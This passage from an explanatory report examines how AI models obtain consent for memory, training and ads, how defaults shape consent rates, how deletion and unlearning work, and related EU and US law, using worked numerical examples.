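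People may also misunderstand what happens to their data. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a study of 846 adults in China, many of whom shared personal information with health chatbots despite serious privacy concerns. They shared it for convenience and because they believed, sometimes wrongly, that the chatbot would keep it confidential. Correcting that belief could make people share less, but better information can also make them share more, as it did when Erlei and colleagues told people the exact odds of a leak.

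The last explanation is resignation. Tran and colleagues' respondents doubted that their chats would stay private, rating their agreement that they would at 40 out of 100 on average. Someone who thinks a company will exploit their data whatever they do may see no point in turning off memory, since they would lose the better answers without gaining any privacy. They would leave it on, just as someone who doesn't mind would. None of these studies tested resignation directly, but a company could do so by giving some users a guarantee they trust, such as deletion checked by an outside auditor, and seeing whether more of them delete their data.

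If users have only weak preferences about tracking, their current choices are a fair guide to what they want. But if much of the sharing is due to friction, ignorance or resignation, a company could have very high consent rates and still be collecting data against most users' wishes.

### How the same users can give 25% consent or 90%

Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users. If memory is off by default, 250 of them turn it on, so the consent rate is 25%. If it is on by default, 100 turn it off, so the rate is 90%. The other 650 leave the setting alone in both cases, perhaps because they don't know about it or don't think changing it is worth the effort.

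Neither rate tells us what those 650 people want. The following table shows two groups of users who would produce exactly the same rates.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Want memory and would turn it on | 250 | 250 |
| Want memory but would leave the setting alone | 450 | 100 |
| Don't want memory but would leave the setting alone | 200 | 550 |
| Don't want memory and would turn it off | 100 | 100 |
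| **Consent under opt-in** | **25%** | **25%** |
| **Consent under opt-out** | **90%** | **90%** |
| **Share who want memory** | **70%** | **35%** |

A company could truthfully report 90% consent in either case, although nearly two-thirds of Group B don't want the feature, and a critic could truthfully cite 25%, although most of Group A do want it. If people change the setting only when they want to, the two rates show only that between 25% and 90% of people want memory.

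The better default also depends on how many people want each setting, which the rates don't show. In Group A, opt-out gives 800 people the setting they want and opt-in gives only 550. In Group B, opt-out gives 450 people what they want and opt-in gives 900. Farronato and colleagues estimate that cookies are more like Group A, so people who must decide separately for each website are best off with a clear banner that accepts cookies for anyone who doesn't choose. Assistants may be different, because storing someone's medical history against their wishes could do far more harm than failing to remember that they like short answers.

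A company could find out which group its users resemble by asking a random sample to choose between equally prominent yes and no buttons, with no default. About 70% of Group A would say yes, compared with 35% of Group B. The result would depend on what the company told users and whether they believed it. It would also apply only to the offer they saw, so agreeing to let an assistant remember chats would not mean agreeing to let it read their email.

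## What makes an opt-in a real choice?

A request for consent should separate users who benefit from tracking from those who are worse off. The company can't do this alone because it doesn't know how much each person minds an assistant reading their email. It can use their answers to tell the two groups apart, but only if those answers depend on what each user wants and not on the wording, the default or the number of taps each choice takes.

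Seven conditions follow:

1. The user knows what the company collects and what it infers.
2. Each purpose has its own switch, so that agreeing to one use does not mean agreeing to others.
3. Refusing does not cost the user the basic service.
4. The default is off, or the company can justify having it on.
5. The company asks when the user can see the benefit.
6. Sensitive topics and other people's data get separate treatment.
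7. Users can reverse the choice as easily as they made it.

### What the law requires

Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" sign of agreement, made through a statement or a clear action. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent. Under Article 7, the company must be able to prove it has consent, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. These rules cover most of the seven conditions, though not the timing of the request.

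However, they apply only when a company relies on consent, which is one of six legal grounds for using personal data under Article 6. Two others are carrying out a contract with the user and pursuing the company's "legitimate interests", unless the user's interests and rights outweigh them.

Similar features can therefore have different legal grounds. Under OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), personalising a user's experience relies mainly on contract and legitimate interests, while personalising ads relies on consent. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists consent as the ground for Gemini's Memory feature, but it also cites using past conversations to make answers more relevant as an example of a legitimate interest. Users must opt in to a feature that relies on consent, whereas a use based on legitimate interests can start without their agreement and leaves them to opt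 out by objecting.

US privacy law mostly works by opt-out, according to Digiday's *OpenAI starts laying foundations for ChatGPT ads in EU*. About twenty states have general privacy laws. California lets people stop companies from selling their data or sharing it for advertising across different companies' sites, and limit some uses of sensitive data. Virginia, Colorado and Connecticut require opt-in consent for sensitive data such as a health diagnosis, and Maryland bans the sale of sensitive data. California's law does not count agreement obtained through manipulative design as consent.

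State rights to opt out of targeted advertising generally don't cover ads that a company chooses based on activity on its own service, so they probably don't cover ChatGPT ads based on the user's chats. They matter more when a company shares data with others. The Keyword reports that OpenAI shares cookie and device identifiers with marketing partners, and that marketing cookies are on by default for free US users but not for Plus or Enterprise subscribers.

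### What users know about memory

Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026), in *AI Never Forgets*, interviewed 20 ChatGPT users about its memory. Most were unpleasantly surprised to learn what it remembered about them, and participants wanted memory to be easier to see and control. Twenty interviews can't show how common this reaction is, but the surprised users had evidently not learned what ChatGPT stored about them by using it.

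Wang and colleagues collected, but did not report, replies that could show how many users know that ChatGPT has a memory. But users can know this without knowing what the memory contains. A better test would ask people to write down what they think the assistant remembers, then show them the stored list and count what they missed.

Companies let users check what an assistant remembers about them. Gemini users can ask, "What do you know about me?", and ChatGPT can show a memory summary and list sources below an answer. But OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary may omit details and that the sources may not include every factor behind a response.

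These tools also come too late to inform the decision to opt in. The vegetarian from earlier may know that the assistant can read grocery receipts but not realise that it could infer money troubles from them. Before the user agrees, a company could show a preview of three or four facts it would infer from that user's own data. This would require some processing before consent, so the user should have to ask for the preview, and the company should delete it if the user then declines to opt in.

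### Why each purpose needs its own switch

Suppose two users put a monthly value on three uses of their chats. Both like personalised answers and dislike the other two uses.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised answers | +$5 | +$3 |
| Training models | −$1 | −$1 |
| Targeted ads | −$3 | −$3 |
| **One button for everything** | +$1, so accepts | −$1, so refuses |
| **Separate switches** | +$5 | +$3 |

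With one button for everything, User A agrees to training and ads, which A would refuse if asked about each separately. User B refuses everything and loses better answers worth $3. Separate switches are better for both users, though the company loses A's data for training and ads. The GDPR's introductory text presumes that consent is not freely given if people can't agree separately to different uses where separate consent would be appropriate.

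ChatGPT users can turn off training without losing memory or their chat history. But if they later rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation, according to its *Data controls in ChatGPT*.

Data collected for one purpose can also be used for another. Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, has a setting for training on the pages a user visits, which is off by default. Users can separately opt in to "browser memories", which are facts the system has drawn from their browsing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* explains that if training on chats is on, it also covers the browser memories that inform those chats. Someone who opts in to browser memories for better answers but refuses training on browsing may therefore still have facts from their browsing used for training.

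Gemini combines several purposes in one switch. Its "Keep activity" setting controls whether Google saves chats in the user's history and trains on them, with human reviewers reading some of them. If it is off, Gemini can't connect to Google Workspace, which includes Gmail. A user who wants dinner suggestions based on emailed receipts has to let Google train on their regular chats too. Training on audio and live video has a separate switch, which is off by default.

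The EU's Digital Markets Act also requires the largest platforms, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, to offer users a specific choice and get their consent before combining personal data from a listed service with data from their other services (Article 5(2)). Gmail is not listed, but Google Search and YouTube are, so Google would need Europeans to opt in before it could use their search history in Gemini. Personal Intelligence, which uses search history this way elsewhere, is not available in the European Economic Area (EEA).

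### What refusing should cost

A vegetarian who refuses the memory feature has to mention their diet again in each new chat. That is unavoidable, because an assistant can't remember a diet without storing it. If the company also lowered the user's daily message limit, it would be penalising them for refusing, since sending messages doesn't depend on memory.

Advertising is a harder case because it pays for the service. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU Court of Justice ruled that people must be able to refuse data uses that the service doesn't need without giving up the service entirely. It added that the company could offer an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Meta and many publishers then asked users to accept tracking or pay, which critics call "consent or pay".

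In 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, concluded that most such offers by large platforms would not produce valid consent. It recommended a third option, free and without behavioural advertising. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act over its offer. The dispute continues. PPC Land's *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads* (2026) reports a complaint filed in Norway in June 2026 against the media group Schibsted.

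PPC Land also cites research that found consent rates of 99% to 99.9% on European sites with payment barriers. In the cookie experiment discussed earlier, users shown a neutral design accepted somewhat more than half the time. The sites and users differ, but a rate near 100% is probably due more to people not wanting to pay than to their being happy to be tracked.

OpenAI brought ads to 31 European countries in August 2026. Pogorelec explains that OpenAI will let users choose before it personalises any ads, and those who decline will see generic ads. The free plan also has an ad-free version with fewer messages and features, and PPC Land asks whether this is a genuine alternative or a form of pressure.

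But Europeans can refuse tracking without choosing the reduced service. They can keep the ordinary free plan with generic ads, which is close to what the Board recommended. They get fewer messages only if they refuse ads altogether, and that limit is easier to defend because the ads help pay for the messages. One weakness is that even generic ads use the current chat, and OpenAI relies on legitimate interests for this instead of asking for consent.

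### Which settings are on by default

| Assistant | Memory of chats | Connected data | Training on chats | Personalised ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On | Off | On | On in the US, off in the EEA and Switzerland |
| Gemini | On at launch, but by consent in the EU and UK | Off | On | Off, as Google does not use the chats for ads |
| Claude | On, except for sensitive topics | Off | On | No ads |
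| Copilot | Unclear | Off | On | – |
| Meta AI | On | On for Facebook and Instagram data | On | On, with no opt-out for chats |
| Le Chat | – | Off | On | – |

The table describes personal accounts. A dash means there is no firm evidence of the default. The defaults for Copilot, Meta AI and Le Chat date from 2024 and 2025 and may have changed. Claude's default for training may also have changed. ChatGPT's memory was on when it launched in 2024, but OpenAI's current help page explains how to turn it off and doesn't give the default. Personalisation of ChatGPT's US ads was on at launch, according to Intelligibberish's *ChatGPT Now Has Ads. Here's What That Actually Means for Your Privacy* (2026), and a screenshot in OpenAI's help pages shows it switched on.

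Most of these companies leave connected accounts off until the user turns them on, but train on users' chats by default. The training default is hard to justify from the user's side, since training on one person's chats does almost nothing for that person.

According to Anthropic, Claude's memory is on by default for members of most organisations created since October 31, 2026, but off by default in older ones.

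When people connect health data to ChatGPT, it can now use the data where relevant without asking each time, unless they have changed their general settings. OpenAI made this the default on September 14 and justified the change in its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) by reporting that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen this setting.

Whether 70% is enough depends on what is at stake for the other 30%. Let *p* be the share of users who want a setting on, *b* what each of them gains if it is on, and *h* what each of the others loses. If both groups are equally likely to leave the default alone, having it on is better when

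$$
p\times b>(1-p)\times h
$$

If 70% of users are willing, the default does more good than harm only if an unwilling user loses less than about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) what a willing user gains. The willing user gains one less interruption. Someone whose depression appears in an answer while a colleague is looking at the screen could lose far more than 2.3 times that, so a 70% majority alone can't justify the default. In OpenAI's favour, these users have already chosen to connect their health data, and ChatGPT still asks before sensitive actions such as emailing a training plan to someone.

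### Asking when the benefit is visible

Users can make a better-informed choice about connecting Gmail if the assistant asks when they need something from it. A driver at a tyre shop who needs their number plate knows that connecting Gmail would let the assistant find it, while a user who has not yet asked the assistant for anything can only guess what connecting it would add.

But the driver is also in a hurry and may agree to permanent access to solve a problem that will be over in five minutes. So the request should offer access for this task only. Gemini already has suitable options for actions it takes on a user's behalf: "Don't allow", "Allow once", "Allow for this chat" and "Always allow".

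Google also has a good way to show users the benefit after they opt in. According to its instructions for Personal Intelligence, users can select "Try without personalization" to get a second answer to the same request. Someone who does this ten times and prefers the unpersonalised answer eight times has good reason to disconnect their accounts. None of the consent experiments discussed earlier compared different times to ask for consent, so the argument for good timing rests more on reasoning than on evidence.

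### Sensitive topics and other people's data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits companies from using data that reveals a person's health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, among other things, unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is an exception, but a contract or a legitimate interest is not. So if ChatGPT's memory records that a European user has depression, OpenAI needs an Article 9 exception as well as its general grounds for personalisation.

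This is hard to avoid in chats because they mix subjects. A conversation about losing a job because of depression includes both money advice and health data. In the 2023 Meta case, the court ruled that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set.

Claude's memory handles this most directly. It leaves out sensitive topics unless the user opts in, and even then it excludes some details, such as criminal history and immigration status, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* lists health, politics and gender identity among the topics that require an opt-in. By contrast, Google warns that Gemini may use sensitive information from the user's chats when memory is on, and suggests temporary chats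 for anything the user doesn't want remembered.

Relying on users to start a temporary chat works badly when a conversation turns personal halfway through. Anthropic's approach depends on the system recognising a sensitive topic, and it may miss one that the user only implies. Neither Article 9 nor The Next Web's list includes money troubles, which the vegetarian may find just as private.

Where information is used matters as well as its topic. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has merged the memories of its chatbot and Cowork, its assistant for carrying out tasks, so what a user says in one can now affect the other. A user might be happy to discuss a difficult boss in a chat but not want that conversation to affect a document they are writing for the boss.

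Real consent is even harder to get when the data is about other people, because a user can't consent for them. To connect Google Photos to Personal Intelligence, users have to turn on a feature that groups photos by face, including the faces of people who may never have heard of Personal Intelligence. OpenAI lets users upload their phone's address book, checks which contacts use its services, and tells the user if others join later.

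Asking every friend a user mentions for permission would be impractical, so a company should limit what it does with those friends' data. An assistant can usually store "partner is allergic to nuts" without the partner's name. The company can also keep such facts out of training and advertising, and use them only to answer the user who supplied them.

### Changing one's mind

Google's instructions for Personal Intelligence show that agreeing can be much easier than withdrawing. A user who sees the invitation can accept with two taps, "Get started" and "Connect all", though further instructions may follow. To disconnect everything on the web, the user goes through the menu, the settings, Personal Intelligence and Connected Apps, then turns off up to four apps, which takes as many as eight steps. A "Disconnect all" button would remove much of the difference.

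Turning a setting back on can also do more than the user expects. If someone turns off Keep activity, Gemini loses access to apps such as Gmail. When they turn it on again, perhaps only to save their chats, Gemini regains access to the apps they had connected before.

ChatGPT's Temporary Chat is supposed to let users have a conversation without memory, without changing their general settings. On August 27, 2026, OpenAI added the option of a personalised version, which draws on existing memories, connected plugins and custom instructions but does not create new memories. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT* found in a check two days later that the non-personalised version was still the default.

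A personalised temporary chat is useful for someone who wants a recipe that suits their diet without adding tonight's guest list to their profile. But users can't switch between the personalised and unpersonalised versions once the chat has started. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, they can save a temporary chat, which turns it into a regular one. If memory and training are on in the account's settings, the saved chat can then be used for both. The user may only have wanted to keep a recipe, so the save button should include an option to keep the chat without allowing either use.

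### A bundled consent screen, rewritten

Suppose the vegetarian opens a new assistant and sees this message: "We use your chats, connected apps and activity to personalise, improve and promote our services." A large "Accept all" button and a small "Manage settings" link appear below it.

The message covers at least five decisions. The company could ask about them separately.

| Question | When the user sees it | If the user says no or ignores it |
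|---|---|---|
| "Remember that you're vegetarian?" | After they mention it while asking about dinner | They mention it again next time |
| "Remember personal topics from this chat?" | When a sensitive topic first comes up | The details stay in that chat |
| "Check your email for grocery receipts?" (once or always) | When they ask for a week of cheap dinners | They can type a budget |
| "Train our models on your chats?" | After a week of use | They get the same service |
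| "Use past chats to choose your ads?" | Before the first personalised ad | Ads depend only on the current chat |

The yes and no buttons should be equally prominent, and each question should link to a page where the user can see the stored data and change their answer. The question about personal topics avoids the word "depression" in case someone else can see the screen.

The vegetarian might answer yes, no, once, no and no. These answers match the preferences described at the start, which the vegetarian could not have expressed by choosing "Accept all".

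### The objection that more choices tire people out

Separating the questions achieves little if nobody reads them, and five questions take more effort than one. Three purposes and four types of data would give 12 switches, or 24 if each had a separate version for sensitive topics. Many people already close cookie banners without choosing, and someone who faces a new request every day may start to approve them all without reading.

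Much of this effort is avoidable, because a company has to interrupt people only if it wants permission they haven't offered. Otherwise, it can leave training and advertising off and put the switches where interested users can find them.

Repeated requests are a separate cause of fatigue. Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence* describes the experience of a user who had decided to leave the feature off. Under the Digital Markets Act, a large platform that needs consent to combine data may repeat a refused request only once a year. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR that would make websites wait six months before asking again about cookies, and let people state their choice once through their browser. The same proposal would make it easier for companies to train AI on personal data without consent, by relying on legitimate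 interests. It needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states to become law. A California law will require browsers to offer an opt-out signal from January 2027.

A company can also decide which questions are worth asking by checking whether the expected harm of acting without permission is greater than the harm of interrupting the user. If the harm of an interruption is 0.05, as in the spreadsheet example, and 5% of users would each lose 0.2 because the assistant remembered which spreadsheet program they use, the expected harm is 0.01 and the question isn't worth asking. If 30% would each lose 2 because it used their health data, the expected harm is 0.6, which is 12 times the harm of asking.

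## What happens when a user clears the data, opts out or leaves?

Withdrawing consent stops an assistant from collecting more data, but it may not delete what the company has already stored. A fact from one chat can end up in many places, and the user's controls cover only some of them.

### Where a fact can survive

The following table combines OpenAI's guidance on memory with its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT*.

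| Where the fact is | What removes it | How long removal takes |
|---|---|---|
| Regular or archived chat | Deleting the chat | Gone from view immediately, and from OpenAI's systems within 30 days |
| Saved memory | Deleting the memory | Logs of it may last up to 30 days |
| Memory summary | Deleting the detail and all its sources | No fixed time, or 30 days after turning off the use of past chats |
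| File in the user's Library | Deleting the file | Backups may keep it for up to 30 more days |
| Connected account | Disconnecting it, and deleting the chats that used it | New access stops, and the chats go within 30 days |
| Search index of a workplace app | Partly up to the administrator | Depends on the app and the workplace |
| Other logs and backups | No control for users | Usually 30 days, but longer for security or legal reasons |
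| De-identified copy of a chat | No control for users | The 30-day limit does not apply |
| Weights of a trained model | No control for users | As long as the model exists |

In workplaces, ChatGPT can index a connected app before anyone asks about it, building a catalogue that lets it find the app's content quickly. OpenAI warns that this indexing can continue for colleagues after one employee disconnects the app.

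Several ChatGPT controls do less than a user might expect. Archiving a chat only hides it. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but leaves the source in place. "Delete and turn off memory" deletes what the summary shows but keeps the chats, so if the user turns memory back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from them. OpenAI may also make limited use of personal context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, even when memory is off.

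Google's Gemini stores data in similar layers but with different time limits. Google deletes saved chats after 18 months by default, which users can change to 3 months, 36 months or never. If a user turns off "Keep activity", Google keeps new chats for 72 hours. Human reviewers read some saved chats, and Google keeps those for up to three years even if the user deletes the originals.

Sending feedback can also lead Google to keep a user's chats. When someone who has turned off the Keep activity setting rates an answer, Google may collect the last 24 hours of their chats along with the rating. It keeps reviewed data for up to three years. If a user gives a pasta recipe a thumbs-down, for example, Google could also keep their conversation about depression from that morning.

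Google says it doesn't delete reviewed chats because they are no longer connected to the user's account. Disconnecting them hides the user's identity from reviewers but also makes it hard to find the right copy to delete. The details in a chat can still identify someone. Storing the chats for less time would reduce this risk without reconnecting them to anyone.

### Erasing one health detail

Suppose the vegetarian from earlier finds a new job and wants ChatGPT to forget their depression. It first came up in a chat in March. By November it is also in a saved memory, a chat about explaining a gap in a CV, a doctor's letter in the Library, and a chat where ChatGPT looked up an appointment in Gmail. The memory summary draws on all of these.

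The user first selects "Don't mention this again". ChatGPT then brings up the depression less, but every copy of the information remains. If the user deletes the March chat, the saved memory is still there. If the user deletes that too, ChatGPT can learn about the depression again from the CV chat.

A more thorough attempt has six steps:

1. Copy out anything worth keeping, such as the finished CV, because OpenAI can't restore deleted chats.
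2. Search regular and archived chats for "depression", the medicine and the clinic, and delete every chat that mentions them.
3. Delete the doctor's letter from the Library.
4. Disconnect Gmail, or delete the appointment email.
5. Delete the saved memory and the detail in the memory summary.
6. Wait at least 30 days.

If the user deletes the memories before their sources, ChatGPT could use the sources to create the memories again. Typing "Forget that I had depression" into an ordinary chat makes that chat another source to delete.

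Conclusions drawn from the deleted chats may remain in the summary. It might say that the user prefers low-pressure jobs, which the assistant inferred from the conversation about depression. A search for "depression" won't find that sentence because it doesn't contain the word. A company could prevent this by recording which chats each sentence of the summary came from, then rewriting the sentence when the user deletes one of them. The same records would allow a "Forget this everywhere" button, which could replace most of the six steps.

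### How to test whether it has gone

A user can first request a data export, which OpenAI recommends for checking which chats an account still holds, and search it for the same words. They can then test ChatGPT by asking, in a new chat with memory on, "What do you know about my health?"

Asking directly is much more likely to reveal a fact the assistant still remembers than waiting for the subject to come up. In the diary study by Sumida and colleagues, direct questions revealed remembered facts 78.8% of the time, compared with 7.9% for ordinary replies. If ChatGPT behaved similarly and each attempt were independent, two direct questions would both miss a remembered fact only 4.5% of the time (0.212²). It would take 37 ordinary replies to reduce that risk below 5%. In practice, similar questions tend to fail together, so asking several different ones is a better test.

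If the user selected "Don't mention this again", ChatGPT might avoid the topic even though it still has the information. A suggestion of therapy doesn't prove that it remembers the user either, because it might suggest therapy to anyone who has lost a job. Asking the same question in an unpersonalised temporary chat helps to show whether the suggestion depends on memory.

An auditor can run a stricter test with an invented fact that nobody could guess:

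1. Open two similar accounts, and tell the assistant in one of them that the user takes a medicine with a made-up name.
2. Check that the assistant can recall the medicine. If it can't, its silence later will prove nothing.
3. Delete the fact with the controls available to ordinary users.
4. After the promised time, question both accounts and request both exports.
5. Search the company's logs, backups, reviewer copies and training data for the made-up name.

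Only the last step could show that a company has deleted the copies that users can't see, and it requires the company's cooperation. Without that cooperation, the other steps can show only that the fact no longer reaches the answers or the export.

### Why a trained model is hard to clear

Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* explains that turning off training or deleting a chat keeps the data out of future training, but does not remove it from models already trained on it or from training runs in progress. If the user had allowed training, Anthropic may also keep de-identified data in its training systems for up to five years.

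The difficulty comes from how training works. In a simple version, each step changes the model's weights θ as follows:

$$
\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\nabla\ell(\theta_t;x_t)
$$

Here *x<sub>t</sub>* is a piece of training text, ℓ measures how badly the model predicts it, ∇ℓ shows how changing each weight would affect that error, and η sets the size of the step. A chat about depression can change a huge number of weights very slightly, and every later step starts from the result. Subtracting that change a year later would not undo its effects, because it also affected the later steps. The weights contain no separate entry for the user's depression that an engineer could delete.

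A fact mentioned once in passing may be impossible to recover from the model. Facts that appear many times or in distinctive wording, such as a phone number, are more likely to be recoverable. But it is hard to know in advance which facts a model will memorise.

Machine unlearning is an attempt to remove the influence of particular data without training the model again from the start. The ideal result is a model that nobody could distinguish from one trained without the data. Let *U* be the model after unlearning and *R* a model retrained without the data. One definition of success requires that for every set *S* of possible models

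$$
e^{-\varepsilon}\le\frac{P(U\in S)}{P(R\in S)}\le e^{\varepsilon}
$$

If ε is 0, unlearning is as good as retraining. If ε is 0.1, no outcome is more than about 10.5% more likely after unlearning than after retraining. If ε is 5, an outcome could be 148 times as likely, so the guarantee is almost worthless.

Researchers have proved guarantees of this kind mainly for simple models. A company could make full retraining cheaper by splitting its data into 20 parts and training a separate model on each, so that deleting a chat would require retraining only one of them. But together the 20 models would probably make a much worse assistant than one model trained on all the data.

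For large language models, researchers therefore rely mostly on tests. Suppose a training chat contained a random four-digit code. A tester can give the model the words before the code and rank all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model assigns to each. If the correct code ranks first, that is strong evidence that the model has memorised it, because this would happen by chance only once in 10,000 tries.

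It is much harder to show that a model has forgotten the code, because a different prompt may still bring it out. Researchers have also recovered apparently forgotten facts by briefly training a model on related ones, or by rounding its weights to save computer memory. As of 2026, researchers can show that a chatbot no longer reveals an unlearned fact in particular tests, but not that the fact has left its weights.

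Memory avoids this problem if the company keeps personal facts out of training. The assistant reads saved facts in its prompt, so deleting every stored copy of a fact removes its effect without changing the model. Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, note that saved memories are typically kept in storage that a company can search like an ordinary database, whereas the contents of a trained model are opaque.

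The kind of personalised training that Kirk and colleagues tested falls between these cases. A company could easily delete one user's list of weights. But that user's ratings would also have shaped the model itself and the components that all users share, and deleting the list would not undo that.

### When a court forbids deletion

In 2025 a US court overrode OpenAI's promise to delete chats within 30 days. The New York Times had sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles. The Times and other news publishers wanted ChatGPT's records as evidence of how often the chatbot reproduced their work. On May 13, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep and store separately all records of its models' output that it would otherwise have deleted from then on.

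The order covered the free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It also covered many businesses that used OpenAI's models in their own software, but not those with a "zero data retention" agreement, whose prompts OpenAI never stored. The court later clarified that the order excluded ChatGPT Enterprise.

OpenAI (2025) objected that the order to preserve user data threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users and disregarded their choices. Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place on June 26. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it reasonable to infer that some users would want to delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Someone who deleted a chat about depression for ordinary reasons also lost the benefit of deletion.

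The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted data as of September 26. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving records from accounts linked to websites that the publishers had listed. In October OpenAI said it was storing the remaining data from April to September separately, and that only a small legal and security team could access it. An American who deleted a chat in July 2025 therefore couldn't assume it was gone by the end of October.

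The publishers also obtained an order for 20 million chats, which Judge Stein upheld in January 2026. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* describes how the company removed or masked private information and restricted copying and printing. The first version OpenAI delivered, in December 2025, contained 19 billion redactions, about 950 per chat, and Judge Wang called the data unusable. OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions the next month. Stronger protection for users can make the records less useful as evidence. In March 2026 the judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more records of ChatGPT's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

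The publishers asked the court in July 2026 to punish OpenAI. They allege that OpenAI kept deleting chats despite the 2025 order and had to replace more than a million of the 20 million as a result (News Plaintiffs, 2026). If so, OpenAI deleted some chats as it had promised users, but breached the court's order by doing so. They also allege that OpenAI had tools for searching large sets of chats, although it had told the court in May 2025 that it had none. An auditor looking for a made-up medicine would need such a tool.

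No provider can promise that a court will never order it to keep data, but providers can limit what such an order would cover by storing less. This protected customers with zero data retention. Temporary chats give weaker protection because OpenAI may keep copies for up to 30 days, and a court could order it to preserve them during that time.

### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances. For example, it applies when they withdraw consent and the company has no other legal ground for using the data, or when they object and the company has no overriding reason to continue using it. The company normally has one month to respond, and can take two more for complex requests. It can refuse if it needs the data to meet a duty under EU or national law, or for legal claims.

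An erasure request under Article 17 of the GDPR can cover data that users can't delete with a button, such as a conclusion about them in a hidden profile. De-identified copies are harder to get erased because, under Article 11, a company that can't tell which copies belong to a user doesn't have to act on the request unless the user supplies information that shows which are theirs. The user could quote a distinctive sentence from the deleted chat, but only if they remember it or kept a copy.

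It is less clear whether the right to erasure covers a model's weights. The European Data Protection Board concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that regulators should consider how likely it is that someone could extract the data. The answer may therefore depend on the same imperfect tests that researchers use to check whether a model has unlearned something.

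Sometimes a user needs to correct data more than to delete it. Loomba and Leong describe an assistant with a record that its user can't eat gluten. When the user asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, the assistant wrongly infers that the user's allergy has gone. The GDPR and California's privacy law both give people a right to correct such errors. California's law also treats inferences used to profile someone as personal information, so the right can cover what the assistant inferred.

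### Taking memories to another assistant

Article 20 of the GDPR gives people the right to receive the data they have provided to a company, in a machine-readable format, and pass it to another company. European regulators interpret "provided" data to include records of what someone did, but not conclusions that a company drew from them. The right should therefore cover the vegetarian's messages, but may not cover a note that the vegetarian worries about money.

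The right to data portability applies only to data that a company processes by automated means on the basis of consent or a contract. OpenAI relies on both contract and legitimate interests for personalisation in Europe, so it is unclear how much personalisation data the right covers. Users can ask one company to send the data directly to another where this is technically feasible.

In practice, users still carry the data themselves. Google lets people bring memories and chats to Gemini from ChatGPT and Claude, but Android Authority notes that the services have no direct connection. The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini update makes it easy to import memories* describes two methods, the first of which follows an approach Anthropic had already used:

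- **A summary:** The user copies a prompt from Gemini into the old assistant, which writes a summary of what it knows. The user pastes this into Gemini.
- **The full history:** The user exports their chats from the old assistant and uploads them to Gemini as a ZIP file of up to 5 GB.

According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, getting the file from the old provider can take up to a day.

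A summary is easy to check and edit, but it contains only what the old assistant selects. It might say that the user is vegetarian but leave out the months of failed recipes that showed which vegetarian dishes they like. It may also omit the dates and sources needed to check whether a fact is still true. The full history keeps more evidence, but Gemini has to interpret it again and may reach different conclusions.

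Neither method moves everything. Permission to read Gmail or a calendar applies to one assistant, so the user has to connect those accounts again. A different model could not use vectors learned from the user's ratings. Past corrections can disappear too. If the user deleted a false memory but kept the chat it came from, the new assistant may make the same mistake when it reads that chat.

A partial transfer can make switching worthwhile. In the earlier lock-in example, the old assistant was worth $15 a month, while the rival was worth $12 to a new user and $17 with a complete profile. If the transfer preserved a share *r* of the profile's value, the rival would immediately be worth 12 + 5*r* dollars a month, matching the old assistant when *r* reached 60%.

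The transfer also carries a privacy risk, because Google treats imported chats like other Gemini activity, which it can use to train its models. Someone who had turned off training in ChatGPT could make years of private conversations available for training by moving them to Gemini. To avoid this, the user would need to check Gemini's training setting first, or import only a short summary without the sensitive parts. Google lets users delete all the chats from one ZIP file together, but this would not undo any training.

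Importing data into a new assistant leaves the original with the old provider and often another copy in the user's downloads folder. Someone who wants to leave ChatGPT completely should export their data, check that the new assistant can use it, and then delete the old account and the exported ZIP file. Deleting the account starts the same 30-day process as deleting a chat, with the same exceptions for de-identified copies and data kept for security or legal reasons.

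## Can an assistant be personal with less tracking?

For many requests, an assistant needs only one or two facts about the user. It can ask for them instead of recording everything the user does, which reduces how much data the company collects. Another option is to process the data on a sealed server, which may handle just as much data as tracking does but is meant to stop anyone at the company from reading it.

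| Alternative | What the company can read | Main cost | Benefit that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking when it matters | The reply | A few seconds each time | Nearly all, if the user knows the answer |
| A profile the user writes | The profile | Writing and updating it | Most for stable facts, little for habits the user hasn't noticed |
| Separate profiles for work, health and home | All the profiles | Choosing the right one | Most, unless a request needs facts from two of them |
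| Processing on the device | Nothing, if the whole task stays there | A smaller model, delay and battery use | Most for simple tasks, less for hard ones |
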